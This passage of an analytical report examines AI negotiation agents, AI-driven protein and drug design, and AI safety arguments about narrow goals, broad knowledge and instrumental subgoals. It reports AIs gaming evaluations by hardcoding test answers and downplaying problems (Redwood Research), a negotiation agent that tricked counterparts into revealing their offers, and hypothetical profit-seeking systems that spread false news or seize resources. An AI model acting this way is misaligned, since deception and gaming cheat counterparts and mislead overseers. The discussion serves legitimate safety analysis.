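As carriers in the balanced market, the top four programs were statistically tied. The two programs that followed fixed rules lost money, while those that guessed what the other side would accept made money, even when the guess was only the other side's last offer plus a fixed amount. But as a shipper in the balanced market, the simplest program, R, came second of nine, and the top eight didn't differ significantly. The programs also differ in much besides their estimates, so the carrier results are only weak evidence that estimating the other side's limit helped.

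When carriers had to compete for fewer shippers, RL's share of jobs fell from 62% to 16%. It earned about $255 on each job it won, compared with about $99 for OPT, but its prices were too high to win most of them. RL had trained on isolated negotiations, where no rival could take a customer away. IS's share fell almost as far because its estimate of its counterpart's limit, though the most elaborate, didn't include the other carriers bidding for the same job.

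Practice against rivals solved that problem for RL2 but didn't make it profitable. In one recorded round as a shipper, its opening offer was about 94% of the most it could pay, and the carriers accepted at once. During training, the input describing its other negotiations never changed, so it never learned to adjust its offers to them. When carriers were scarce, no program did significantly better than any other as a shipper, which suggests that the shortage mattered more than skill.

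De Avila-Armenta and colleagues also tested nine open language models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Each model negotiated alongside R, OPT2 and ML2 for 40 simulated days in each role. Against OPT2 and ML2, the language models lost 32 of 36 comparisons and won none. Against R, they lost ten and won four. Two of those four wins came from models that often failed to complete a deal. Failed deals scored zero, and R was losing money, so these models came out ahead. The best language model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, made a higher average profit as a shipper than any other participant, but the difference was not significant. The 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model closed only 2.5% of its deals because it kept exceeding a 90-second time limit on the researchers' workstation.

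These losses are poor evidence about what current models can do, since all nine models date from 2024 or early 2025 and many of their failures involved formatting or speed. The task also gave them little use for what they knew about people, because they negotiated only over price and only against programs. ML2 had learned from several hundred practice negotiations, including some against three of the four programs it then faced.

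### Warmth, dominance and preparation

In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) ran a contest between AI agents that negotiated by talking. They asked 253 people to write instructions for an agent, then had every agent negotiate with every other one over a used chair, a rental agreement and a job offer. The rental and the job involved several issues, so each side could give way on one in return for another. All the agents ran on the same small language model, GPT-4o-mini. The 2025 version of the paper covers about 120,000 negotiations. The version later published in *PNAS* covers more than 180,000, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026).

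A language model rated each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy, and for dominance, meaning assertiveness and competitiveness. In the multi-issue negotiations, the researchers' estimates imply that raising warmth from 0 to 100 increases the chance of a deal from about 57% to 73% and adds about 260 points to a score that starts at about 1,200. Warmth raises scores mainly by making talks less likely to break down. Among negotiations that ended in a deal, the warmest agents scored about 60 points less than the coldest, and the most dominant scored about 40 points more than the least dominant. In the chair negotiation, where one side's gain was the other's loss, warmth produced more deals but no significant gain in the value an agent claimed.

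These effects are small. Warmth and dominance together explain less than 1% of the variation in points. Extreme instructions could still hurt an agent's results. MIT Sloan reports that other agents often walked away from "The Art of the Deal", an agent told to use ruthless tactics. "Therapist 2.0", which was told to build rapport and then get as much value as possible, did well on every measure.

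An agent can be warm without modelling anyone, because it can thank every counterpart in the same way. The tactic works if counterparts react to courtesy, as language models trained on human writing apparently do. Only the person who wrote the agent's instructions needed to expect that reaction.

Preparation is more closely related to opponent modelling. The overall winner, NegoMate, had instructions to reason through its position before every negotiation, including the counterpart's likely priorities and what each side knew that the other didn't. It reached a deal 81% of the time and ranked in the 99th percentile for the total value its deals created, the 93rd for the value it claimed and the 97th for the impression it left. The instructions also covered NegoMate's own goals, its walkaway price and ways to keep its plans private, so it's unclear how much of its success came from thinking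 about the other side.

The agent that claimed the most value, "Inject+Voss", tricked its counterparts into revealing the offers they were prepared to make. Like the industrial spy in Howard's bidding example, it got this information directly and didn't need to infer it. It ranked in the bottom 4% of the contest for the impression it left. That would matter more in the real world, where people can refuse to deal with someone again.

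### Project Deal

The agents in the competition had the same knowledge but different instructions, whereas Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) varied the AI model. In December 2025, Anthropic gave 69 employees $100 each to spend on one another's belongings in an office marketplace. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, and agents then did all the bargaining in ordinary language, without checking back with them. In the market whose results counted, the agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total.

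Anthropic ran three more versions of the market at the same time. In two of the four markets, everyone's agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

| Effect of having Opus and not Haiku | Estimate | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
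| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |

The average price was about $20, so having the stronger model was worth roughly 12% to 13% on each deal. In one case, agents for the same buyer and seller traded the same broken folding bike for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to sales or prices once Anthropic accounted for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices.

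Participants rated deals by Opus and Haiku as almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 was even. Anthropic concluded that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the price difference. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku. This split could be chance or a real preference that a group of 28 is too small to confirm.

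Opus presumably had a better model of buyers and sellers than Haiku did, but it was also better at other things, such as keeping track of several conversations, so Project Deal doesn't show which advantage earned the extra money. It does show one way that a good model of a person's tastes can fail. One agent judged its owner's taste correctly but, not knowing what they already owned, bought them a snowboard identical to one they had.

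### Diplomacy with and without human games

The board game Diplomacy allows a more direct comparison between agents that have learned from people and agents that haven't. Seven players control the great powers of Europe before the First World War. They negotiate, write their moves in secret and reveal them all at once. Players usually need help from others to make progress, but nobody has to keep a promise. In the "no-press" version, players can communicate only through their moves.

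In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Anton Bakhtin, David Wu, Adam Lerer and Noam Brown of Meta trained an agent called DORA to play Diplomacy entirely by self-play. It became superhuman in a two-player version of the game, as self-play programs had in chess and Go. In the seven-player version, its strategy was incompatible with those of agents whose training had started from human games.

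The number of players explains the difference. In a two-player game like chess, an agent can play safely without knowing who its opponent is. In a seven-player game, it needs allies, and there are many stable sets of conventions about whom to support and when to retaliate. An agent trained through self-play learns one of these sets, which may not be the one people use, so it could play badly with them.

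Bakhtin and colleagues then gave their agents a model of human play. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), they first trained a policy τ to imitate moves from human games. During self-play, they penalized strategies that departed from it, so that each player's policy π maximized:

expected score(π) − λ × D(π, τ)

D measures how far the two policies differ. If λ is very large, the agent imitates people, including their mistakes, and if λ is zero, it ignores them. In between, it looks for better moves that still make sense to human players. In a 200-game tournament with 62 people, two versions of the resulting agent, Diplodocus, both had higher average scores than every human who played more than two games. The comparison with DORA is imperfect because the researchers also changed other parts of the method, but it is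 strong evidence that a model of human play helps an agent that has to cooperate with people.

CICERO, which Meta's team described in *Science* in 2022, also conversed with the other players. It predicted each player's moves from the board and the messages so far, chose a plan, and used a language model to write messages that fitted the plan. It played 40 games in an online league against 82 people and averaged 25.8% of the available points, more than double its opponents' average of 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

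CICERO's model of people was narrow. Its training in Diplomacy used records of players' moves and messages, which were enough to predict allies and rivals on the board without information about their lives outside the game.

Later research suggests that CICERO won more through its moves than its conversation. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues ran about two dozen games in which CICERO consistently outplayed people but was weak at persuasion and deception. Newer agents tend to start from general-purpose language models. *Richelieu* (2024) describes one that improved through self-play, without using human Diplomacy games, and outperformed CICERO. Alexander Duffy and colleagues (2025) built software that lets ordinary language models play the full game without special training. Unlike DORA, these agents have learned about people, because their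 underlying models were trained on an enormous amount of human writing.

### When the terms are open

MiCRO doesn't need a model of the other side because someone has already listed every issue and option. Project Deal had no such list. One employee's agent offered a free day with her dog, and after a long discussion another agent accepted on its owner's behalf. MiCRO could have made that offer only if its designer had included a day with a dog among the options.

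The same limitation could cost the shop money. Suppose the manufacturer has to pay wages on Friday, and a deposit today would be worth $400 to it but cost the shop only $50. The shop could offer the deposit in exchange for $200 off the price. Its gain from the deal would rise from $600 to $750, and the manufacturer's from $600 to $800. Two MiCRO agents would still settle for $600 each, because none of the nine deals on their lists includes a deposit. To suggest one, the shop has to guess that a small manufacturer might be short of cash, or recognize a hint of it in an email. That takes some knowledge of how businesses work, and other negotiations might require knowledge of illness, lawsuits or family quarrels.

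People also remember how others have treated them, and their alternatives change during a negotiation. Neither is true of the agents in ANAC's traditional problems. The contest's newer problems do reward attention to the opponent. For example, the *Automated Negotiation League* for 2027, still in preparation, will score agents partly on how well they mislead the other side about their own preferences.

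A negotiator with enough power can often avoid open-ended talks. A large retailer can send its suppliers a form listing the negotiable terms and the options for each, and a simple program can then handle thousands of suppliers. The retailer will miss deals like the one with the deposit, but it may save more on negotiating than it loses. A small supplier that needs the retailer's business can't impose a format, so it has more to gain from working out what the retailer wants.

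## Does designing a drug require knowledge beyond biology and chemistry?

Of the three examples, drug design looks the most likely to need only a narrow world model, because a drug acts on molecules, while businesses and negotiators deal with people from the start. But "design a drug" can mean anything from finding a molecule that sticks to a particular protein to getting a medicine to the patients who need it.

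### Five objectives in one instruction

| Objective | What the score depends on | Where people and institutions enter |
|---|---|---|
| Bind a target | The shapes and charges of the molecule and the target | Only in the choice of target |
| Be safe in the body | Dose, breakdown in the liver, effects on other proteins | Rules on animal tests; what else patients take |
| Succeed in a trial | Whether the target matters in the disease, how large the effect is, how the trial measures it | Doctors recruit patients, who may skip doses or drop out |
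| Win approval | Evidence of benefit and harm, quality of manufacture | Regulators set the standard and weigh the evidence |
| Be prescribed, paid for and taken | Advantages over existing treatments, price, convenience | Doctors, insurers, rival companies and patients all make choices |

A drug can meet one of these objectives and fail the next. In a trial of about 15,000 people, Pfizer's torcetrapib hit its target and raised "good" cholesterol by about 70%, but more people died in the group taking it than in the comparison group. Pfizer abandoned the drug in 2006. The missing knowledge was biological, so knowing more about patients' behaviour or regulators wouldn't have helped.

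Exubera, an insulin that patients inhaled instead of injecting, failed after regulators approved it in 2006. The inhaler was bulky, insurers resisted the price and few doctors prescribed it. Pfizer gave up on it the next year and took a charge of $2.8 billion. Insurers may also refuse to pay for an approved drug. The American regulator approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm in 2021, but Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, refused to pay for it outside clinical trials.

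During trials, failures like torcetrapib's are more common than commercial ones. In *Why 90% of clinical drug development fails and how to improve it?*, Duxin Sun and colleagues (2022) attribute 40% to 50% of failures to drugs that don't work, about 30% to toxicity, 10% to 15% to poor drug-like properties, and about 10% to weak commercial need or poor planning. These figures leave out drugs that fail after approval, as Exubera did.

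The best molecule can depend on the objective. Suppose an infusion prevents 40% of hospital admissions among patients who keep taking it, and a daily pill prevents 30%. If half of all patients keep up the infusions and 80% keep taking the pill, the infusion prevents 20% of admissions overall and the pill 24%. A system scored on how well the drug works when people take it would choose the infusion, and wouldn't need to predict how many people will keep taking it. A system scored on total admissions should choose the pill, but to do that it has to predict how many patients will keep up each treatment.

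### Specialist models and the first objective

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what it can bind to. Structure predictors such as AlphaFold predict the shape from the chain. Many design programs work in reverse, proposing a shape that would fit against the target and then a chain that should fold into that shape. A structure predictor checks the candidates, and a laboratory makes the best ones and measures the hit rate, which is the share that bind to the target.

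Early projects had to test 10,000 to 100,000 designs to find any that bound, while recent methods need tens to hundreds (Shanehsazzadeh, *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, 2026). ESMFold2 is one of the strongest recent specialist models. Biohub, a non-profit research organization, released it (Rosetta Commons, *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution*, 2026) and used it to design binders against five targets in cancer and immunology. Between 36% and 88% of the compact designs bound, depending on the target.

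Antibodies are harder to design than compact proteins. *Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate* (2025) reports that Chai-2, a specialist model, designed 20 antibodies or smaller antibody fragments for each of 52 targets. About 16% of the designs bound, and at least one design bound for half the targets. Going from design to laboratory results took less than two weeks.

Biohub calls its release "a world model of protein biology". This fits how this report uses the term, since the models predict how proteins fold and interact, but the world model is narrow. Its training on protein sequences gave it no information about hospitals or insurers, and finding a binder doesn't require any. For the first objective, then, these specialist systems are good counterexamples to the claim that a narrow objective requires a broad world model.

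### General-purpose models as protein designers

In November 2026, OpenAI tested whether a general-purpose model could do some of the specialists' work. GPT-6.2 designed three-dimensional shapes for small proteins by reasoning and writing ordinary code. For one target, it first proposed how its protein might interact with the target protein, then wrote programs to explore shapes that would support that interaction. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports evidence of binding to all five targets in its first laboratory experiment.

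Specialist models still supplied the amino acid sequences for GPT-6.2's shapes and selected the candidates to test, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026). The protein company Onava made 322 designs, of which 35 (10.9%) bound their targets. The Japanese site oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) reports that more than half of these, 18, bound IL-17A, while eight bound VEGF-A, five PD-L1, three IL-7Rα and one TrkA.

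The hit rates were much higher when the GPT-6 models started from proteins that already worked. In a second experiment, 70% of 182 antibody fragments with redesigned binding loops bound their target. So did 66% of 272 redesigned fragments of therapeutic antibodies, according to 凤凰网.

In computer tests, the general models looked stronger still. On a benchmark for designing proteins around a given structural feature, an unreleased OpenAI research model succeeded 43.7% of the time, compared with 27.8% for the specialist program RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. But OpenAI acknowledges that its models may have memorized parts of some benchmarks, according to oaoage. OpenAI also warned in an earlier post about its own specialist protein model, *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences*, that computer tests of protein models are often of limited value.

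In Shanehsazzadeh's experiment at Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview ran specialist models instead of replacing them. Each researched its targets, chose where on each protein the designs should bind, installed open-source design programs, improved the candidates and delivered 30 ranked designs per target. Two outside laboratories then made and tested the designs unchanged. Of the 1,320 designs, 354 bound to their targets.

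| System | Division of the work | Share that bound |
|---|---|---|
| RFdiffusion, in its original paper | Specialist model designs | 19% |
| ESMFold2 | Specialist model designs compact proteins | 36% to 88%, by target |
| Chai-2 | Specialist model designs antibodies and fragments | 16% |
| GPT-6.2 | General model designs shapes; specialists add sequences and select | 10.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | General models plan, choose tools and rank; specialists design and score | 26.8% |

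These projects used different targets, laboratories and definitions of binding, so the table isn't a ranking. But the two projects with general-purpose models shared some targets. On IL-7Rα, 49 of Claude's 90 designs bound. Three of GPT-6.2's did, or about 5% if OpenAI divided its designs evenly among the targets. On VEGF-A, Claude's hit rate was 60% and GPT-6.2's was about 12% on the same assumption. For now, a general model that uses good specialist tools seems to do better than one that generates the structures itself.

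Claude's broad knowledge of biology probably helped it choose where on each target its designs should bind. For ten of the targets, researchers already knew where a natural partner binds, and on eight of those at least 91% of Claude's designs aimed at that site, though the prompt had told Claude to prefer surfaces that might affect the protein's function. Claude relied mostly on specialist models' scores to rank the finished designs, and its ranking did no better than those scores. On a measure where a random order would get 0.35, Claude's ranking got 0.48 and the specialist models' recalculated scores got 0.52.

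Knowledge of people had no obvious use in drug design and made little visible difference to the results. Opus 4.8, which had wired thousands of dollars to fraudulent wholesalers in Vending-Bench 2, achieved a hit rate of 22.6% when it designed for many targets at once, compared with 26.7% for Mythos Preview working in the same way. The Japanese site らぼまる's *OpenAI、GPT-6が専用モデルなしでタンパク質構造と配列を設計できると発表* (2026) quotes OpenAI's announcement about GPT-6, which suggests that the models draw on mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology.

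Neither project went beyond testing whether designs bind their targets. Shanehsazzadeh did not test any design for biological activity, and oaoage relays OpenAI's caution that tests of stability, activity and safety come later. Even binding was hard to predict. None of Claude's 90 designs for a bacterial protein called MBP bound to it, although the specialist models had scored them nearly as highly as the designs for VEGF-A, most of which bound to their target.

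### Who did what for rentosertib

Rentosertib, a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs, has gone much further. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that it had dosed the first patient in what it calls the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. Phase 3 trials are the large, late trials that regulators usually rely on.

AI did most of its work early in the drug's development. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren et al., 2024) describes how Insilico used software to identify the enzyme TNIK as a promising target for treating fibrosis, and then to generate a molecule that blocks it. Going from target discovery to a candidate for further testing took about 18 months. People had already chosen to work on fibrosis, and laboratory staff made the molecules and tested them in cells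 and animals. Even at this stage, the software may have used some information about institutions, because Insilico's target-ranking software can score targets on research grants and publications as well as on biological data.

Doctors lead the Phase 3 trial of rentosertib. 金融界's *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* (2026) names Xu Zuojun of Peking Union Medical College Hospital as lead investigator, with two other physicians as co-leads. They plan to enrol 320 patients at 47 centres in China and give each the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks, without patients or doctors knowing who gets which. The main endpoint, which determines whether the trial succeeds, is how fast patients' forced vital capacity (the amount of air they can blow out after a full breath) declines over the year.

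Patients care more about breathing comfortably and living longer than about their measured lung capacity. But lung capacity is easier to measure within a year, and regulators have accepted it before. The trials that led to the approval of nintedanib, an established drug for the same disease, used the same endpoint over the same 52 weeks. Choosing an endpoint turns the broad aim of helping people with scarred lungs into a narrow objective, and choosing well takes knowledge of medicine and of what regulators will accept.

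The number of patients the trial needs also depends on whether they keep taking the drug. If a fifth of the people on the drug stop taking it and get no benefit, the average effect in the drug group falls by a fifth. The number of patients needed grows with the inverse square of the effect, so a trial would need 1/0.8² ≈ 1.56 times as many people, or 500 instead of 320, for the same chance of detecting a benefit. In the earlier 12-week Phase 2a trial of 71 patients, liver problems and diarrhoea were the side effects that most often led patients to stop treatment.

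Software might take over some of these decisions. Insilico also has a program that predicts whether trials will succeed, partly from their design, so AI may have informed this trial too, but "AI-driven" mainly describes how the company found the target and the molecule. Trial and error would be a poor way to learn to make the other decisions, because it takes at least a year to find out that a trial's endpoint was badly chosen, and the trial cannot easily be repeated.

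### Drexler's case for dividing the work

Drexler argued in 2019 that even work this varied doesn't require a single system with a broad goal. He was responding to AI safety researcher Nate Soares's example of a superintelligent system told to cure cancer. That instruction doesn't rule out stealing resources, covering the planet with robotic laboratories or kidnapping people to experiment on. Excluding these actions seems to require a definition of human welfare, which nobody has.

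Drexler replied that biomedical research consists of many tasks, including developing techniques, running experiments, modelling biological systems, managing projects and allocating money, and that it involves patients, physicians, regulators and legislatures. Different AI systems could do different tasks. People would still decide which research to fund, which experiments to perform on living subjects and which treatments to use, as law and professional rules already require in many cases. No AI component would need a definition of human welfare, because people would judge particular proposals as they came up.

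He gave a similar account of engineering design, which he divided into these parts:

1. An interface turns the client's words and sketches into an informal description.
2. A second component turns the description into technical specifications and helps the client revise them.
3. The core of the system generates designs, simulates them and scores them against the specifications.
4. A library stores useful pieces of earlier designs.
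5. People and software screen the finished designs, and experience with the products informs later work.

None of these components has the job of improving the world in general or improving itself. Drexler expected the demand for efficiency to keep each one limited to its task, as with AI services in general.

Anthropic's protein project resembles this scheme. One campaign had a bounded task, which was to produce 30 designs for each of 14 targets within 48 hours, using $50,000 worth of computing. Claude divided the work further among sub-agents and specialist models, but one general-purpose model read the literature, made the plan, chose the tools and ranked the results. Drexler expected the components of real design systems to be more specialized than those in his outline, whereas the coordinating component here was far more general than the task.

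The main reply to Drexler is that someone or something must still understand the whole project to choose the subtasks and combine their results. Ngo made this objection to AI services in general, and drug development provides many examples. Suppose a safety team finds that a drug harms the liver at high doses. The company could lower the dose, exclude patients with liver disease, require monthly blood tests or look for another molecule. A lower dose may weaken the effect and so require a larger trial, excluding patients shrinks the market, and monthly tests may put off doctors. Separate specialists can estimate each of these drawbacks, but they can't choose among the options without a way of comparing them.

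Drexler accepts much of this. He writes that managers of research must weigh competing proposals by their costs and benefits to people as well as their technical merits. The design system he describes also models what people want and would object to, so it includes standard features by default and drops options with bad side effects. His proposal therefore still involves broad knowledge, some of it inside the AI. He argues only against the need for a single agent that pursues human welfare as its own objective.

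### Where the broad knowledge goes

A designer can work without some of this knowledge if someone else has already applied it, as happened in the protein project. Companies generally need to test a drug in animals before they give it to people, so a binder is more useful if it also binds the animal version of its target. Claude's prompt included this as a secondary goal, and 130 of the 233 binders that the laboratory tested on mouse proteins bound those too. Claude could have pursued this goal without knowing that regulators exist, because the people who wrote the prompt had already translated the need for animal testing into a requirement about which proteins to bind. They had also excluded several design tools because of their licences.

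Claude needed a lot of instruction to join the subtasks. Only about a third of the 16,000-word prompt covered the science and its tools. The rest was about how to delegate, check results, pace spending and report, and the researchers revised those parts over several test campaigns until Claude could run by itself for a day or two. But these are project management instructions, and most of them would apply equally well to designing a bridge.

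Drug companies do something similar with a target product profile, a document that sets out what a new drug should treat, how patients should take it and how safe it must be. In the earlier example, a chemist who reads "one pill a day" doesn't need to know how often patients miss infusions. The profile works like a value-equivalent model because it keeps only the conclusions that affect the choice of molecule and leaves out the reasons for them.

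A design system given only the requirement to bind to mouse proteins, and not the reason for it, has the same weakness when conditions change. In April 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration announced a plan to phase out animal testing requirements for some drugs, starting with monoclonal antibodies. If that plan succeeds, binding to mouse proteins will matter less, and the system may keep rejecting drugs that are better for people but don't bind to those proteins.

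Division of labour therefore moves most of the broad knowledge to whoever writes the specifications, but it can also reduce how much anyone needs. A trial team can copy an endpoint that regulators have accepted before without working out how regulators think, although this works only for diseases with a suitable precedent. The knowledge can also be spread across many people. A large company's toxicologists, statisticians, lawyers and sales staff can each supply a part, and regulators catch some of the mistakes that happen because nobody understands the whole project.

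That arrangement is slow and expensive, so companies have a reason to hand more of the coordination to AI. A general-purpose model that designs a binder can already answer questions about trial endpoints and insurers' objections.

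## Which safety arguments depend on keeping the two kinds of narrowness apart?

A general-purpose model that designs a protein has a narrow objective and a lot of knowledge that the job doesn't use. Some common arguments about AI safety overlook this combination. Each of the four inferences below can be right in some cases, but only with a premise that people often leave out.

| Inference | Premise it lacks |
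|---|---|
| The goal is narrow, so the system will know little | The task rewards little knowledge, and developers gave the system no more than the task rewards |
| The system knows much, so its goals are broad | Whatever gives a system broad knowledge also gives it broad goals |
| The task is bounded, so strong optimization of it is safe | The score counts every serious harm, and the system pursues the task its developers meant |
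| The goal is narrow, so its subgoals are too | The best means available lie within the goal's own subject |

### From a narrow goal to little knowledge

Suppose a consultant says that a company's stock-ordering software couldn't deceive the staff who supervise it, because it only orders stock. That argument is reasonable if the software is a small program trained on sales records, but not if it is a general-purpose model whose training text covered fraud, office politics and how auditors work.

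Richard Ngo said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), that a system in a narrow domain can memorize rules of thumb or store all the information it needs. Long tasks, varied surroundings and scarce data call for a system that can do more with less information. A narrow objective can involve all three difficulties, as making a profit does.

Drexler argues that pressure for efficiency removes abilities a system doesn't use. This is another reason to expect ignorance, but only if developers penalize the system for its size and running time. He suggests they could set this penalty higher than the real cost of computing to keep the system's abilities narrow.

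Developers have mostly adapted general-purpose models instead. In a 2023 review of his report, Drexler wrote that he had envisioned specialized systems and that language models had shown how one general technology could provide many distinct services. He concluded that generality makes specialization easier. That may be true of the jobs a system does, but a model specialized for ordering stock can still contain information about how auditors work.

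### From broad knowledge to broad goals

Drexler's example of translation shows that a system can know a lot without having broad goals. Google trained its translation software on tens of millions of sentence pairs. One version handled 12 language pairs with no more parameters than a single-pair version, and it represented sentences with the same meaning similarly across languages. To translate better, the system would need more knowledge of the world, with no obvious limit on how much, but its task would still be to take in one text and return another. Learning more chemistry would help it translate chemistry textbooks without giving it any reason to interfere in a laboratory.

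Drexler also appeals to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. People usually cite the thesis to warn that a very capable system might have terrible goals, but it also implies that such a system could have translating one sentence as its only goal.

The thesis, though, is about which combinations are possible, not which ones training tends to produce. In 2023 Drexler found the evidence from language models mixed. The models had acquired broad knowledge with little or no practice at acting in the world, which eased one of his worries. But they had also learned to imitate many kinds of people, so a prompt could lead the same model to pursue a bounded goal or to propose plans for world conquest. He called this "far from reassuring". A prompt can therefore make a model act ambitiously even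 if it had no ambitious goals before.

*Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes of training* offers a stronger link between ability and goals. It concerns systems that could do new science on the scale of curing cancer, and the argument has three steps:

1. People can specify such a task only by its outcome, because nobody knows the steps in advance.
2. The obstacles are too varied and unfamiliar for a system to have memorized a response to each.
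3. The system must therefore work out, as obstacles arise, which actions still lead to the outcome.

A system like this behaves roughly like an agent that chooses actions for their consequences. It resembles a cook who has to produce a cake whatever is missing from the kitchen, rather than one who only has to follow the recipe.

This argument is fairly convincing about hard projects, but it starts from what a system can accomplish, not how much it knows. It also doesn't establish that the system's goals are broad, since a system could overcome every obstacle to curing one cancer and then stop. The conclusion that such systems would be dangerous also requires the premise that training on behaviour is too imprecise to determine which goal a system ends up with. That premise might be true, but such imprecision would be just as worrying in a system that knew only chemistry.

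Broad knowledge can also help a system obey restrictions. A system that obeys a ban on false statements can still mislead someone by choosing which truths to mention. A ban on manipulation is harder to evade, but following it requires the system to predict what a person will come to believe and whether they would object if they knew what the system knew. Drexler likewise proposed training systems on news, fiction, law and philosophy to predict which actions people would approve of.

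### Why profit differs from translation

Drexler made an exception to his claim that broad knowledge is safe, warning that the same understanding could bring "enormous risks" if applied to unconstrained profit maximization by autonomous corporations. Elsewhere he imagined a system that can read from and write to the internet and aims to move as much money as possible into certain accounts. It could bet that a company's shares will fall, then make them fall by manipulating the news or crashing a power grid.

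Translation and profit differ in how long the work lasts, what the system can do, and whether the score depends on how the world reacts. The cases below help separate these differences.

| System | What it can do | What determines its score | Can it gain by influencing people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translator compared with finished human translations | Return a text | A fixed text | No |
| Translator scored on readers' clicks | Return a text | Readers | Yes, by making the text more exciting |
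| Adviser scored on a client's profit | Return a text | The client, then the market | Yes, by persuading the client |
| Trader with internet access for one day | Trade, post and send messages | The market | Yes, by spreading false news |

Duration can't be the whole explanation. The trader could do a lot of damage before the market closed, while a translation service could run for ten years without becoming dangerous if it were scored on each sentence separately, because nothing it did to one sentence would help it with the next.

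The adviser has the same action space as the translators, since it can only return text. But its text can affect the market by changing what the client does. The action space still matters, because a translator that could edit files might replace the human translations used to score it.

The two translators differ only in their scores. If a politician "declined to comment", the translator scored on clicks might score higher with "refused to answer". It needs no more time, knowledge or access than the other translator to do this. The source of the score therefore best explains why knowledge of people can become dangerous. Duration and action space largely determine how much harm is possible. For example, a translator can slant a headline, while a corporation with a bank account and thirty years can fund a political party.

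Translation against a fixed text is at the safe end on all of these measures, so it's weak evidence about tasks in the middle, such as negotiating a contract. Drexler left open how many tasks resemble translation.

### When strong optimization makes a bounded task worse

Drexler argued that stronger optimization can make a system safer, because an optimized component would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". For this to hold, he said, the objective must be bounded in space, time and scope, and the score must include penalties for using resources and for side effects that matter to people.

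People who infer that a system is safe because its task is bounded tend to overlook side effects. Suppose a system has until Friday to clear one field of weeds. One herbicide kills 95% of them, while another kills 99% but also poisons the fish in a stream. If the score counts only dead weeds, a weak optimizer might pick the first herbicide, but a strong one will pick the second. If the score also penalizes dead fish, strong optimization favours the first.

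A system may also pursue the score in ways its developers never intended. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, current AIs routinely do this by writing the expected answers to test cases into their code, training on the test set or downplaying problems. Many coding tasks are tightly bounded, and cheating on one usually does limited harm. Redwood Research is more concerned that some systems may be motivated to perform well in training and evaluations generally, because that motivation would continue after any particular task ended.

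A system that does exactly what someone asks can still be dangerous if the request is harmful. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* gives the example of a malicious expert who uses a model with powerful abilities in biology, but no general intelligence, to develop a new biological weapon. Keeping such a model focused on its task would make it more useful to the expert. Drexler also lists bad actors among the main risks of AI services.

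### Can a small goal have enormous subgoals?

Drexler reports a remark that Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, made in conversation in about 1990. Minsky said that playing the best possible game of chess is a narrow goal, but that turning all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery could be a subgoal of it. Bostrom later generalized the point in his instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that a wide range of final goals would give intelligent agents reason to pursue the same subgoals, including survival, keeping their goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources.

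Real chess programs have not done this. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, Ngo observes that systems far less general than people had expected solved several of AI's "grand challenges", including chess. But an ordinary chess program can only choose legal moves, so it can't buy more computers, even if they would help. Minsky's remark applies to an agent that can act outside the game and aims to play the best chess possible, not just to find a good move in the current position.

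Another objection is that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow points out that being a billionaire would help most people achieve their aims, yet few of them try to become one, because the attempt would take so much time and would probably fail. Stopping to acquire resources would only delay an agent whose sole goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Gallow finds that an agent whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires does have some tendency to preserve those desires, leave less to chance and keep more choices open. But he finds no general tendency for such an agent to seek survival, greater intelligence, better technology or more resources.

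These results weaken predictions about an agent whose goals are entirely unknown. They are less reassuring about an agent that maximizes profit, because that goal isn't drawn at random. Money is a resource, so such an agent is already trying to acquire resources before it has any subgoals.

Drexler's reply to Bostrom depends on how far ahead a system's goals extend. Bostrom's thesis covers agents whose final goals concern the future, while a translation system has no goal beyond the sentence it is translating. Drexler argues that long-term subgoals would waste resources in any task of limited scope and duration, and that essentially all practical tasks have such limits or could be given them.

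### Testing the reply on a quarterly profit target

Suppose a company tells a system to make as much profit as it can in 90 days and gives it no credit for anything later. A $900 machine that brings in $20 a day pays for itself in 45 days, so the system should buy one only in the first 45 days. A $5,000 research project that would bring in $50 a day takes 100 days to pay off. The system should never start it, even though it would be an excellent investment over a few years. In this case, the deadline works as Drexler says it should. It would also discourage other slow projects, such as building up political influence.

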